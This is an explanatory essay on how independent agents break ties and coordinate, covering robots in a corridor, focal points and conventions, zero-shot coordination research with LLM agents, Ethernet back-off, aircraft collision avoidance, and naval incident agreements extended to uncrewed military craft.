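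Both robots then wait in (11/13)² of meetings, about 72%, and they collide in (2/13)², about 2.4%. One goes and the other waits in the remaining 26%. Each robot's expected payoff is 2/13, about 0.15. If the robots repeated the same gamble after every mutual wait until at least one of them went, one meeting in twelve would end in a collision.

If both robots have the rule that the westbound one goes, that robot gets 2 and the other gets 1. The average is 1.5, nearly ten times what they could expect without a rule. Any other shared tie-breaker gives the same average, because it always leads to one of the two good outcomes. Even a robot that always has to wait gets 1, more than six times what it could expect without a rule.

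The tie-breaker is also a *self-enforcing rule*, meaning that each party does best by following it as long as the others do. The westbound robot would get 0 instead of 2 if it waited, and the eastbound robot would get −10 instead of 1 if it went.

If the companies cooperated fully but could not use any difference between the robots, they would achieve much less, because they could only pick the best common value of *p*. The average payoff, 3*p* − 13*p*², is highest when *p* is 3/26, where it is only about 0.17.

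### Where a tie-breaker can come from

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Such a choice is a *focal point*, an option that people pick because they expect others to notice it too.

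Schelling also tried a problem closer to the corridor case. Two players had to name the same side of a coin to win anything, but heads paid one of them $3 and the other $2, and tails paid the reverse. Most players on both sides named heads, including those who would get the smaller share. But in 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported that labels that worked well as focal points when payoffs were equal often failed when the two players' payoffs differed even slightly. The robots' owners each want their own robot to go first, so an option that merely stands out may not be enough to coordinate them.

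A *convention* is more settled than a focal point. It is one of several workable patterns of behaviour that each party follows because it expects the others to. The philosopher David Lewis developed this account in *Convention* (1969), with an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. The two people could reconnect only if one rang back while the other waited, and residents came to expect the original caller to ring. It would have worked equally well for the other person to ring, but once everyone expected the original caller to do it, nobody had a reason to do anything else.

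The biologist John Maynard Smith found a similar solution in models of animal contests. Two animals want the same territory, and a serious fight would do more harm than the territory is worth. One strategy, which Maynard Smith called "bourgeois", is to fight as the first occupant and give way as the newcomer. If almost every animal does this, a newcomer that fights gets hurt and an occupant that gives way loses its territory for nothing, so natural selection keeps the strategy in place. The reverse strategy, in which the newcomer wins, can also be stable in the models, though it seems to be rare in nature.

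In 1978 Nick Davies tested the idea on speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for sunlit patches on the forest floor. The resident won every contest, usually within seconds. When Davies tricked two males into treating the same patch as their own, their contests lasted about ten times longer. Later experiments suggested that residents may win because they are warmer or more aggressive, so the butterflies are weaker evidence for the strategy than they first seemed. The experiment with two residents is still relevant to robots, which can also disagree about who was there first.

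### What both robots must observe

A first-in rule for the corridor depends on the robots agreeing which of them entered first. Suppose their clocks differ slightly, so that they disagree in a fraction *q* of meetings. In half of those disagreements both robots register themselves as first, and in the other half both register themselves as second. A robot that registers itself as first then faces a probability *q* that the other will also go. Going is better than waiting only if 2 − 12*q* is greater than *q*, which means *q* must again be below 2/13. If the robots disagree in more than about 15% of meetings, a robot with priority does better to wait, so the rule is no longer self-enforcing.

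Smaller error rates also reduce the average payoff, which is 1.5 − 6.5*q*. Disagreement in 5% of meetings lowers it from 1.5 to about 1.2. Direction of travel is a better tie-breaker than arrival time here, because two robots facing each other in a corridor are very unlikely to both be heading west.

Each company must also know that the other's robot uses the rule, or both robots may stall, as they did after the building manager's email. With these payoffs, a robot should go only if the other has at least an 11/13 chance (about 85%) of waiting. If one robot in five ignored the rule and drove ahead, a company should program its robots to wait even when they had priority.

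### Agents that have never met

Companies can meet both conditions by testing their robots together. Without such tests, independently developed robots must work together at their first meeting with no practice or prior communication, a problem researchers call *zero-shot coordination*.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) started the modern work on this problem. Developers often train game-playing programs by *self-play*, in which a program practises with copies of itself. In cooperative games, the copies develop conventions that other programs do not share. In one example, two players must each pull one of ten unlabelled levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but two separately trained programs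 will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can tell apart from the others without a shared convention.

Other-Play finds that lever by changing the practice partner. During training, the partner uses the same strategy as the program, but with the game's interchangeable features randomly relabelled. Formally, the method chooses the strategy that maximises

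E[*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where *J* is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from those that leave the game unchanged. A program that relies on "the third lever" now scores badly because its partner's third lever may be a different one. A program that relies on the 0.9 lever is unaffected.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Other-Play training shuffled the card colours, which are interchangeable. For each method, they trained twelve versions of a program with different random starting points and network designs. Out of a maximum of 25, ordinary self-play versions scored about 24 with their own training partners but only 2.5 with one another. Other-Play raised the score between separately trained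 versions to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the researchers added a training task about which cards were safe to play. With that task but without Other-Play, the score was 17.7.

Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The test was small and covered only one game, and the method needs someone to specify in advance which features are interchangeable. The method can also miss private conventions. One version used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours cannot expose.

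The corridor is harder for Other-Play. If the two ends are interchangeable, "westbound goes first" is as arbitrary as "pull the third lever", and no option stands out as the 0.9 lever does. Robots that avoided every arbitrary distinction would have to randomise, and could average 0.17 at best. To do better, they need a shared convention, but Other-Play is designed to avoid conventions that strangers may not share.

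*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes several successors to Other-Play, including off-belief learning, which first trains agents to read a partner's past actions only for their literal content. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) observes that suppressing arbitrary conventions does not determine which of several equivalent options agents should coordinate on, and proposes using shared attention as the signal. In the corridor, this might mean a lit sign that both robots can see, where each can also see that the other is facing it.

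Most of this research assumes that the agents share one score, but the caterer and the parcel company each want to go first. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends the Other-Play objective to agents with separate payoffs, though its subject is how opinions spread. The usual test is also a concern because it pairs programs that differ only in their random starting points. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well the methods withstand differences in implementation, which two companies' robots would have.

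### Language models as strangers

A language model can reason about a situation from a description, without practice games. It can also use the meaning of words to break ties, which was difficult for earlier programs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested whether these abilities help agents coordinate. Some agents consulted a model before every move. Others ran a complete program that a model had written in advance, which had to work with a program written separately.

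One of their games, Narrow Tunnel, closely resembles the corridor example. Two agents start at opposite ends of a five-square passage and must swap places, but the middle square holds only one of them. They move simultaneously and lose a point for every turn they take. A run counted as a failure if they lost 20 points or more. When both agents consulted instances of the same model every turn, they failed in none of 50 runs with Grok 4.1 Fast and in 2% with GPT-5.2. Programs written by different models failed in 17% of runs, and programs written separately by the same model failed in 20%. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent consulting a model can reconsider after a blocked move, while a finished program can respond only in ways already written into it. The 20% figure is imprecise because it comes from only three pairings per model.

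A signalling game showed why the agents often failed to agree. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp to signal which it is, and the other must guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show the other the animal. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used a lit lamp to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each model's reasoning presented its own choice as the usual or natural one. Programs often relied on alphabetical order, which can reverse when the description is translated. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German *Katze* comes after *Hund*.

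Newer models are not reliably better. At the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 chose the safe option of revealing the animal 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it only 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers give all their agents the same short set of coordination principles. Their hand-written version warns against arbitrary conventions and against roles that the players could equally well swap. With it, all sixteen tested pairings of models in the signalling game chose the safe option. In another game, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it too long. The same principles raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in this game from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to go first. A shared instruction for the corridor would therefore have to specify a tie-breaker.

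### Random waiting times

Even identical computers on a network can break ties if each waits a random time before trying again. Norman Abramson's ALOHA network, which linked computers across Hawaii by radio in the early 1970s, used this method. When two computers transmitted at once, they garbled each other's messages. If both had then waited exactly one second before resending, they would have garbled them again.

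Ethernet, the standard for wired local networks, developed the idea into *exponential back-off*. In its original shared-cable form, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A computer listens until the cable is quiet, then transmits while continuing to listen.
2. If it detects another transmission, it stops and draws a random whole number of short time slots to wait, either 0 or 1.
3. After a second collision it draws from 0 to 3, after a third from 0 to 7, and so on, doubling the range up to 1,023.
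4. After sixteen failed attempts it gives up and reports an error.

Two computers pick the same slot with probability 1/2 after the first collision, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third. The chance that they are still tied after all three is 1/64. Doubling the range of slots after each collision matters most when dozens of computers compete, because a short range would leave many of them tied.

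Back-off creates a random difference between the robots rather than relying on an existing one. In the corridor, each robot could draw a waiting time of 1 to 10 whole seconds. The robot with the shorter time would go, and the other would see it coming and reverse. They would tie in 10% of draws and have to draw again. The draws must be independent, since identical robots with identically seeded random-number generators would always draw the same time.

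Computers on an Ethernet network detect a tie when their messages collide, which takes a few millionths of a second. Robots would have to detect each other's first movement and stop before touching. The companies would also need to agree on the range of delays, because a robot that drew only 1 or 2 seconds would go first 85% of the time against one that drew from 1 to 10. Ethernet produced a similar imbalance without any cheating, because a computer that had just succeeded started again with the shortest range while its rival was still drawing from a longer one. A busy computer could therefore win several times in a row.

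### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Aircraft on a collision course have no time for repeated draws. Their collision-avoidance units instead exchange messages and use a fixed number to break ties. Every unit of the standard type, TCAS II, works with a transponder that has a unique 24-bit address on a radio link called Mode S. Two units coordinate in four steps:

1. Each unit regularly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest.
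2. If that time falls below a threshold, between 15 and 35 seconds depending on altitude, and the aircraft are likely to pass too close, the unit chooses to climb or descend, usually whichever gives more separation.
3. It sends its choice to the other unit, which selects the opposite direction if it has not already chosen.
4. If both units chose at the same moment and picked the same direction, the one with the higher address reverses its choice.

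The units aim for a vertical separation of 300 to 700 feet, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*. Golden Rivet (2003) describes the tie-break in step four in a pilots' forum post, *TCAS II Logic Question*, and notes that such simultaneous choices happen only occasionally.

The address meets both conditions for a tie-breaker. It is unique, each unit receives the other's, and the common standard ensures that both compare addresses the same way. At Überlingen the two units chose opposite directions, but one crew followed the controller instead.

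Using the address for more than the initial choice caused trouble. According to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004), the aircraft with the lower address became the master, and only the master could start a reversal if the original plan was going wrong. The other aircraft could reverse only to stay opposite to the master. Partly for this reason, an early proposal for improving reversals would have helped in only half the cases of one known problem. An arbitrary number works well for choosing between two equally safe plans, but it is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to notice that a plan has failed.

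The improved reversals came with version 7.1 of the software. According to *TCAS RA Reversal*, this version monitors whether both aircraft are following their instructions. New aircraft will meet old ones for decades, so designers cannot simply replace the rule in the new ones. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, therefore requires a newer system, ACAS X, to remain fully interoperable with version 7.1.

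### Social laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, wanted to prevent most conflicts with *social laws*, which are sets of restrictions on the actions agents may take in given situations. Every programmer obeys the law and can count on the others to obey it. For instance, if all robots keep to the right on a wide path, they never meet head-on and don't need a supervisor or a negotiation.

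Their main example is a group of robots moving on a square grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. One possible law makes every robot follow the same circuit through the entire grid. The robots never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot that has just passed its destination must make nearly 10,000 moves to get back to it.

A more flexible law uses a coarser network of one-way lanes over the grid. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes before the one travelling along a row. Because the lanes are one-way, only one robot can arrive from each at a time, so this second rule always breaks the tie. The robots need to detect others one square away, and there must be few of them relative to the size of the grid. A trip that would take *t* units of time on an empty grid then takes at most *t* + 2*n* on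 an *n*-by-*n* grid, plus a term that becomes relatively small on large grids. For a 60-unit trip on the 100-by-100 grid, the main part of that limit is 260.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find good laws. They described each agent by a finite set of states and actions, and marked some states as *focal states*, between which an agent must always be able to travel. A law is useful if, for every such trip, it leaves the agent a plan that works whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The law must therefore restrict agents enough to keep them out of each other's way without forbidding the trips themselves.

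They proved that finding a useful law is *NP-complete*. Checking a proposed law is fairly quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The search is difficult because a ban that makes one trip safe may make another impossible. With 20 possible bans there are about a million combinations, and with 60 about a billion billion. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a journey. Each clause becomes a step that the agent can take only if the law forbids a conflicting action elsewhere, so a law that permits the whole journey also solves the puzzle.

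Finding a law is NP-complete, but designers need to do it only once, before the robots start work, so a long computation is acceptable. The problem also becomes manageable if only a few actions can change any given state and three further conditions hold: the number of focal states is fixed, every trip has a plan that follows a predictable sequence of states, and those plans are short. If any one of these three conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. A person can check every possible law by hand for a single corridor, but a city's pavements have too many states for that.

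Getting robots to obey a law is harder when they have different owners. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Under the one-circuit law, a robot in a nearly empty warehouse would save thousands of moves by taking a short cut, so its owner would be tempted to allow it. Owners have no such reason to break the corridor's tie-breaking rule while the other robot follows it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer useful laws that restrict agents as little as possible. Such laws let each owner change a robot's tasks or abilities without interfering with the others.

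### When the same robot always waits

A self-enforcing tie-breaker can still be unfair. If the robots meet six times a day on 250 working days a year, and the lunch robot is always heading west, a westbound-first rule gives the caterer 3,000 points a year and the parcel company 1,500. The parcel company does better than it would without a rule, but it has good reason to ask for a different one. Aircraft largely avoid this problem because a crew seldom has much reason to care whether it climbs or descends, as long as the other aircraft does the opposite.

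*Rotation* gives each company 2,250 points by letting the robots take turns, but both robots must remember who went last. If the parcel robot's log misses a meeting, each robot may treat the next turn as its own. A calendar rule, such as westbound first on even dates, needs no log of past meetings, although a company could move its busiest deliveries to its favourable days.

A *lottery* is harder to exploit. The building could install a display that picks a direction at random whenever two robots enter. Following the display is self-enforcing for the same reason as following a fixed tie-breaker, and each robot earns an average of 1.5 points per meeting. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium* because both robots base their choices on the same signal.

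Robots that can exchange messages do not need the display. In 1981 the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin by telephone. In a version for the corridor, each robot secretly picks 0 or 1 and sends the other a coded form of its number, after which it cannot change its choice. Once both have sent their codes, they reveal their numbers. The westbound robot goes first if the numbers match; otherwise the eastbound robot does. Neither can control the result, because each must commit to a number before learning the other's. The companies would have to agree that a robot that refuses to reveal its number loses the toss, because otherwise it could back out whenever it was about to lose.

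Equal chances are wasteful if one robot has much more to lose from waiting. If going first with hot lunches is worth 4 points to the caterer instead of 2, always letting the lunch robot go first produces a total of 5 points per meeting, compared with an average of 4 under a lottery. But a rule that gives priority to hot food depends on honest labels, and the parcel company could start labeling its documents as hot food.

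## Agreements layered on older agreements at sea, in the air and in orbit

The high seas have no authority that could post a tie-breaking rule, as a building manager could at the corridor doors. When warships of two rival states meet there, they share only the rules their governments have already accepted. Rivals seldom agree to write a complete new set. More often they have made a *layered agreement*, which keeps a broader agreement in force and adds rules for cases the broader one does not settle.

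The main example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Both navies already had to follow the collision regulations for all ships. The agreement required captains to keep following them and also to refrain from actions they did not mention, such as mock attacks. Diplomats class it as a *confidence-building measure*, an arrangement between states, short of arms control, meant to prevent accidents and misreadings.

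### The rules for every ship

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea are the base layer. They are needed because two ships in international waters have no common authority to tell them who goes first. Besides the crossing rule described earlier, an overtaking ship keeps clear of the one ahead, and two power-driven ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard. Most ships give way to one whose work restricts its movements, such as a carrier launching aircraft. Warships must also follow the rules. According to the US Navy's *Commander's Handbook Annotated Supplement* (1997), Navy regulations order everyone responsible for its ships to observe them diligently.

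The regulations allow a harbour authority to add special rules for its own waters, provided they conform as closely as possible to the general ones, and allow a government to give its warships additional signals and lights.

These rules work well when both captains want to pass safely, but a captain who wants to be a nuisance can exploit them. If a destroyer steers to a position off a rival's starboard bow, the crossing rule obliges the rival to turn away. The destroyer's captain can then repeat the maneuver while arguing that he has followed every rule. The regulations also don't cover aircraft overhead or aiming a gun at a passing ship.

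### What the 1972 agreement added

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and both sides' ships and aircraft made threatening moves. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two sides reached an agreement after two rounds of negotiation, one in Moscow and one in Washington.

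The 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to observe both the letter and the spirit of the collision regulations. The word "spirit" covers a destroyer that deliberately maneuvers to gain the right of way. Because the negotiators referred to the regulations instead of writing their own, the agreement could remain in place when the regulations changed. The U.S. Naval Institute recorded that delegates of 46 nations met in London that October to revise the 1960 regulations. The agreement therefore relied first on the 1960 version and later on its replacement.

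Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, describes the provisions in detail. Several make a general duty more specific. Every ship must avoid a risk of collision, but a ship watching the other navy must also keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger the ships it is watching. Captains may not hinder the other side's formations, or its ships while they launch aircraft or take on supplies.

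Other provisions cover matters that the regulations do not address. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and they may not launch objects towards those ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must use the greatest caution when approaching, and may not perform aerobatics over ships.

Much of the rest concerns warning the other side. A ship signals that it is about to launch aircraft, or that submarines are exercising nearby, using the International Code of Signals or special signals the two navies agreed on. As a rule, each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

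The agreement sets no minimum distances. A committee was to study whether fixed distances would be workable, but according to the US Navy, distances were left to prudent seamanship. This was probably wise for human captains, because a safe distance in fog differs from one in clear weather, and a captain bent on harassment might treat a fixed limit as permission to come right up to it. A fixed distance would be more useful to a programmer who has to decide when an uncrewed boat should turn away.

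The two navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of these quiet meetings in the mid-1980s, told the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet admiral had admitted a violation by a Soviet pilot and said the pilot would be punished. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* (Mccurdy, 2021) reported one in Moscow in May 2021.

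The first review also added a 1973 protocol, in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. Other governments then copied the 1972 agreement, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve NATO members with such an agreement. Most of the later versions ban hazardous lasers, which the original does not.

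In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed another agreement, on dangerous military activities. It covers accidental entry into the other's territory, harmful lasers, and interference with command networks. It also specifies radio frequencies, such as 121.5 megahertz for a first call between aircraft, and lets the two sides designate "special caution areas" where their forces must stay in contact. Either side can cancel a designation by giving notice, without withdrawing from the rest of the agreement.

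### Fewer incidents and a deliberate collision

Pedrozo (2012) reports that two years after the 1972 agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. In 1985 John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Collisions and near-collisions also became less severe, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine officer, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

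A 60% fall is large, but relations between the two countries were improving in those years anyway, and the totals depend on what the navies chose to count as an incident. Zhang's *Beyond Competition*, which draws on American records of the negotiations, is more sceptical. It concludes that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way best suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. That criticism matters less if the aim is only to keep ships from hitting each other, since a captain can confront a rival while following it at a safe distance.

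On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately pushed into the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* off Crimea. CNAS treats this as a case of a state violating an agreement once it became inconvenient, but it is doubtful that the 1972 agreement covered the collision. The agreement applies to the high seas, which both sides understood to include the other international waters beyond the territorial sea. The American ships were in Soviet territorial waters, where they claimed a right of innocent passage, meaning harmless transit without permission. The Soviet Union disputed that warships had this right there.

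The quarrel was about the general law of the sea, and the two governments resolved it at that level in 1989 with a joint statement that all ships, including warships, may make innocent passage without asking first. More rules about signals and distances would not have resolved it. Supplementary rules help little when the parties disagree about who may be in a place at all.

### Two agreements for the Pacific

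The 1972 agreement did not cover encounters between a Chinese frigate and a Vietnamese or American one. The collision regulations applied to both ships, but the ships had no common procedure for encounters between navies that did not trust each other. In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular gathering of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries have joined.

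The Code sets out standard radio procedures and a vocabulary of short signals, so that two crews without a common language can tell each other what they are doing. It advises commanders against aiming weapons or fire-control radar at the other ship and against aerobatics near it. It leaves the collision regulations in force and relies on them for manoeuvres. The Code is voluntary. China had opposed earlier drafts because they referred to possible legal standing, so this was probably one of the concessions needed to get the Code adopted.

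In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed a memorandum of understanding on encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between their aircraft. They had held regular talks under a consultative agreement since 1998, but the memorandum was their first detailed set of rules of behaviour. Under it, commanders should avoid shining lights at the other side's bridge or lasers at its personnel, and neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. For much of the rest, the memorandum refers to the Code, which provides radio phrases, and to the collision regulations, which include the duty to turn when ships cross paths.

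In 2018, Southeast Asian defence ministers extended the idea to the air with voluntary guidelines for military pilots. Under these guidelines, pilots should keep two-way communications open and follow existing aviation conventions.

The Pacific agreements have a weaker record than the 1972 one. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of an American one in the South China Sea, and in June 2023 another cut across an American ship's bow in the Taiwan Strait. CNAS judged that both manoeuvres broke the collision regulations, despite the memorandum. The memorandum may still have had some effect, because nobody knows how many encounters there would have been without it, but no fall in encounters comparable to that of the early 1970s is on record.

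One explanation is that China and the United States disagree about whose waters they are in. If Chinese commanders regard an American ship as an intruder, a rule about how ships pass each other does not address their complaint. How the two sides handle incidents may also contribute. The U.S. Naval Institute contrasts the discreet American-Soviet reviews with today's practice of publicising incidents, which means each side's leaders may first learn of a unit's alleged misconduct from social media.

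UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against giving the two countries a full equivalent of the 1972 agreement. It contends that China's conduct in the South China Sea is incompatible with the spirit of such an agreement, and that the collision regulations and regional arrangements already provide whatever measures the two navies need. The second point is persuasive for crewed ships, since lack of guidance is hardly the problem when a captain comes within 45 yards of another ship, but it is weaker for vessels that the existing agreements leave out.

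### A drone outside the definition

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft, over the Black Sea. According to the Department of War's *Russian Fighter Strikes U.S. Unmanned Aircraft*, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone several times, one of them struck its propeller, and American forces had to bring it down in international waters. Russia denied any contact. JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023) reports that Russia blamed the drone's abrupt manoeuvring and said the drone had entered a temporary airspace regime that Russia had announced for its war in Ukraine.

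Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that dumping fuel and flying in front of the drone would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. The agreement's wording supports him, because it defines aircraft as "manned" military craft. In 1972 that word excluded hardly anything that mattered. The 1989 agreement on dangerous activities (United Nations, 1990) defines aircraft without mentioning a crew, but the specific activities it restricts do not include flying dangerously close to another aircraft over open water, so neither agreement covered this manoeuvre against a drone.

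The general law still applied. Just Security's *The Russian Intercept of the U.S. Reaper and International Law* concludes that the Russian pilots almost certainly breached the duty of "due regard", which requires states using the high seas and the airspace above them to respect other states' interests in doing the same. This standard is so open and vague that, although it can support a diplomatic protest afterwards, a pilot or a programmer cannot work out a safe distance from it.

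Agreements on military aircraft have few older rules to build on. The civil aviation convention exempts these aircraft from its detailed procedures as long as they fly with due regard for civil aircraft, whereas the collision regulations bind warships in full. The United States' own policy requires its state aircraft to follow the civil procedures in international airspace when practicable (Maluf-Mas, 2025). An agreement on military aerial drones would therefore have to set out many rules that an agreement on uncrewed ships could borrow from the collision regulations.

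A better definition would probably not have prevented the loss of the Reaper. CNAS doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the incident, because a state that wants to violate an agreement can do so. An American official quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Su-27 Collided With U.S. MQ-9 Over Black Sea* thought the pilots meant to interfere with the drone but hit it through incompetence. If that is right, an applicable rule might have made the pilots a little more careful, and it would have given the two navies a specific rule to discuss at a review.

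The Reaper had a human pilot on the ground, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. An autonomous aircraft would have fallen outside the definition in the same way, and nobody would have been at the controls to judge what the fighters were doing.

### Proposals for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) had proposed a new layer two years before the collision, an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 one and on older wartime rules for ships that operated far from their commanders. A human officer can act on an instruction such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre feared that an autonomous system would carry out its programming even when its commander would have wanted something else. Current language models can interpret such an instruction, which weakens this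 argument, but two navies' models may interpret it differently.

Under the agreement Horowitz and Scharre proposed, states would write down how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. The text need not be legally binding, but an unwritten understanding would leave too much to guess. States would also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, perhaps over a hotline during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted the agreement to reduce doubt about how far a human intended a machine's actions. For example, if an uncrewed boat swerves towards a frigate, the frigate's captain needs to know whether the boat is attacking or has a software fault.

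They discussed marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, but noted that "level of autonomy" is an unclear concept, that many systems switch between modes, and that even the operators of automated weapons have misunderstood what their own equipment was doing. A rival navy that misread a marking and relied on it could be worse off than one that saw no marking.

Few people had worked on the subject. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charitable funder Founders Pledge, describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore whether such an agreement was feasible. After a workshop on the question, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on it that day than on all previous days combined.

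Shugart then examined what each existing agreement would need. If an American and a Chinese uncrewed patrol boat cross paths in the South China Sea, the crossing rule determines which gives way. But other parts of the collision regulations refer to a lookout, a ship's master and sound signals, and it is unclear how those apply to a boat with nobody aboard. The boats are not warships under the Code for Unplanned Encounters, and apparently not under the 2014 memorandum either, because of how the memorandum defines its terms.

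The memorandum discourages pointing lasers at personnel, but this doesn't cover using a laser to blind the cameras of an uncrewed boat. It also has no guidance on jamming the radio link through which people ashore control a boat, which might be the most dangerous interference for an uncrewed vessel. The usual voice frequencies may be useless if neither boat carries equipment to talk on them.

Shugart proposes three steps. First, the United States would declare, preferably with allies that have joined the 2014 Code, that its uncrewed vessels and aircraft will follow the Code and the memorandum. It would then negotiate small amendments with China to extend the existing agreements to uncrewed systems. In the meantime, both sides would follow the general sea and air rules as far as practicable while they wait for the international bodies to revise them.

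A fuller agreement would come last. It would provide radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft and commit both sides not to blind sensors or disrupt control links. Each side would have a way to announce that one of its machines had "gone rogue", meaning it was no longer under effective control. Uncrewed craft would carry no nuclear weapons, and in periods of tension the two militaries could announce areas where these craft would operate only if unarmed.

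At every step, a party could suspend the new measures, apart from the nuclear ban. Suspension would return everyone to the existing framework, which is an advantage of adding a layer over writing a replacement. If China and the United States replaced the collision regulations with a special code for drones and then abandoned it after a dispute, their drones would have no agreed rules. If they suspend a layer, the crossing rule still requires one of the boats to turn. But the fallback only works if both machines learn of the suspension at about the same time. If one boat follows the additional rules for an hour while the other does not, they may be worse off than with either set alone, as the crews over Überlingen were.

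### Whether the rules would last through a crisis

CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution tested Shugart's options in a tabletop exercise. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, a confrontation in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both the United States and China deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. Their reasons are covered with other unilateral rules.

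This was the judgement of one group of experts after playing through one scenario. The exercise could not measure how many collisions the rules would prevent, and the players and organisers imagined how the machines would behave.

Shugart also reports a serious objection from the exercise: in a full-blown crisis, one or both sides may set the measures aside. Drones are useful then because losing one kills no one. A government that wants to show resolve can shoot down or ram a drone where attacking a crewed ship might start a war. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* likewise finds that decision-makers on both sides of an incident regard drones as less escalatory than crewed craft, and cites border incidents in several regions. Governments might not want rules that protect drones as carefully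 as crewed ships, because such rules would remove this option.

But the same reasoning offers no reassurance when a drone's mistake puts people at risk, for example when an uncrewed boat collides with a crewed frigate. CNAS considers encounters between crewed and uncrewed craft at least as likely as those between two drones, and potentially more serious. It would make sense for the rules protecting crews to be stricter than those protecting machines, and to stay in force if the others are suspended.

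Agreements that fail to prevent violence can also still limit it. India and China had several agreements to limit forces and weapons along their disputed border, but these did not stop deadly clashes in 2020. However, the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down. Cooperation has broken down further since then. Shugart mainly hopes his own measures would make a crisis less likely by preventing accidents in ordinary times.

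### Negotiations up to late 2026

Several international bodies have been writing rules for autonomous systems, but mostly not about encounters between them. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has come closest to an encounter rule. In early 2024 it still planned to have voluntary guidance on autonomous ships in effect in 2025 and a mandatory version in 2028. In 2025 it set a later timetable, under which a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory code would enter into force in January 2032.

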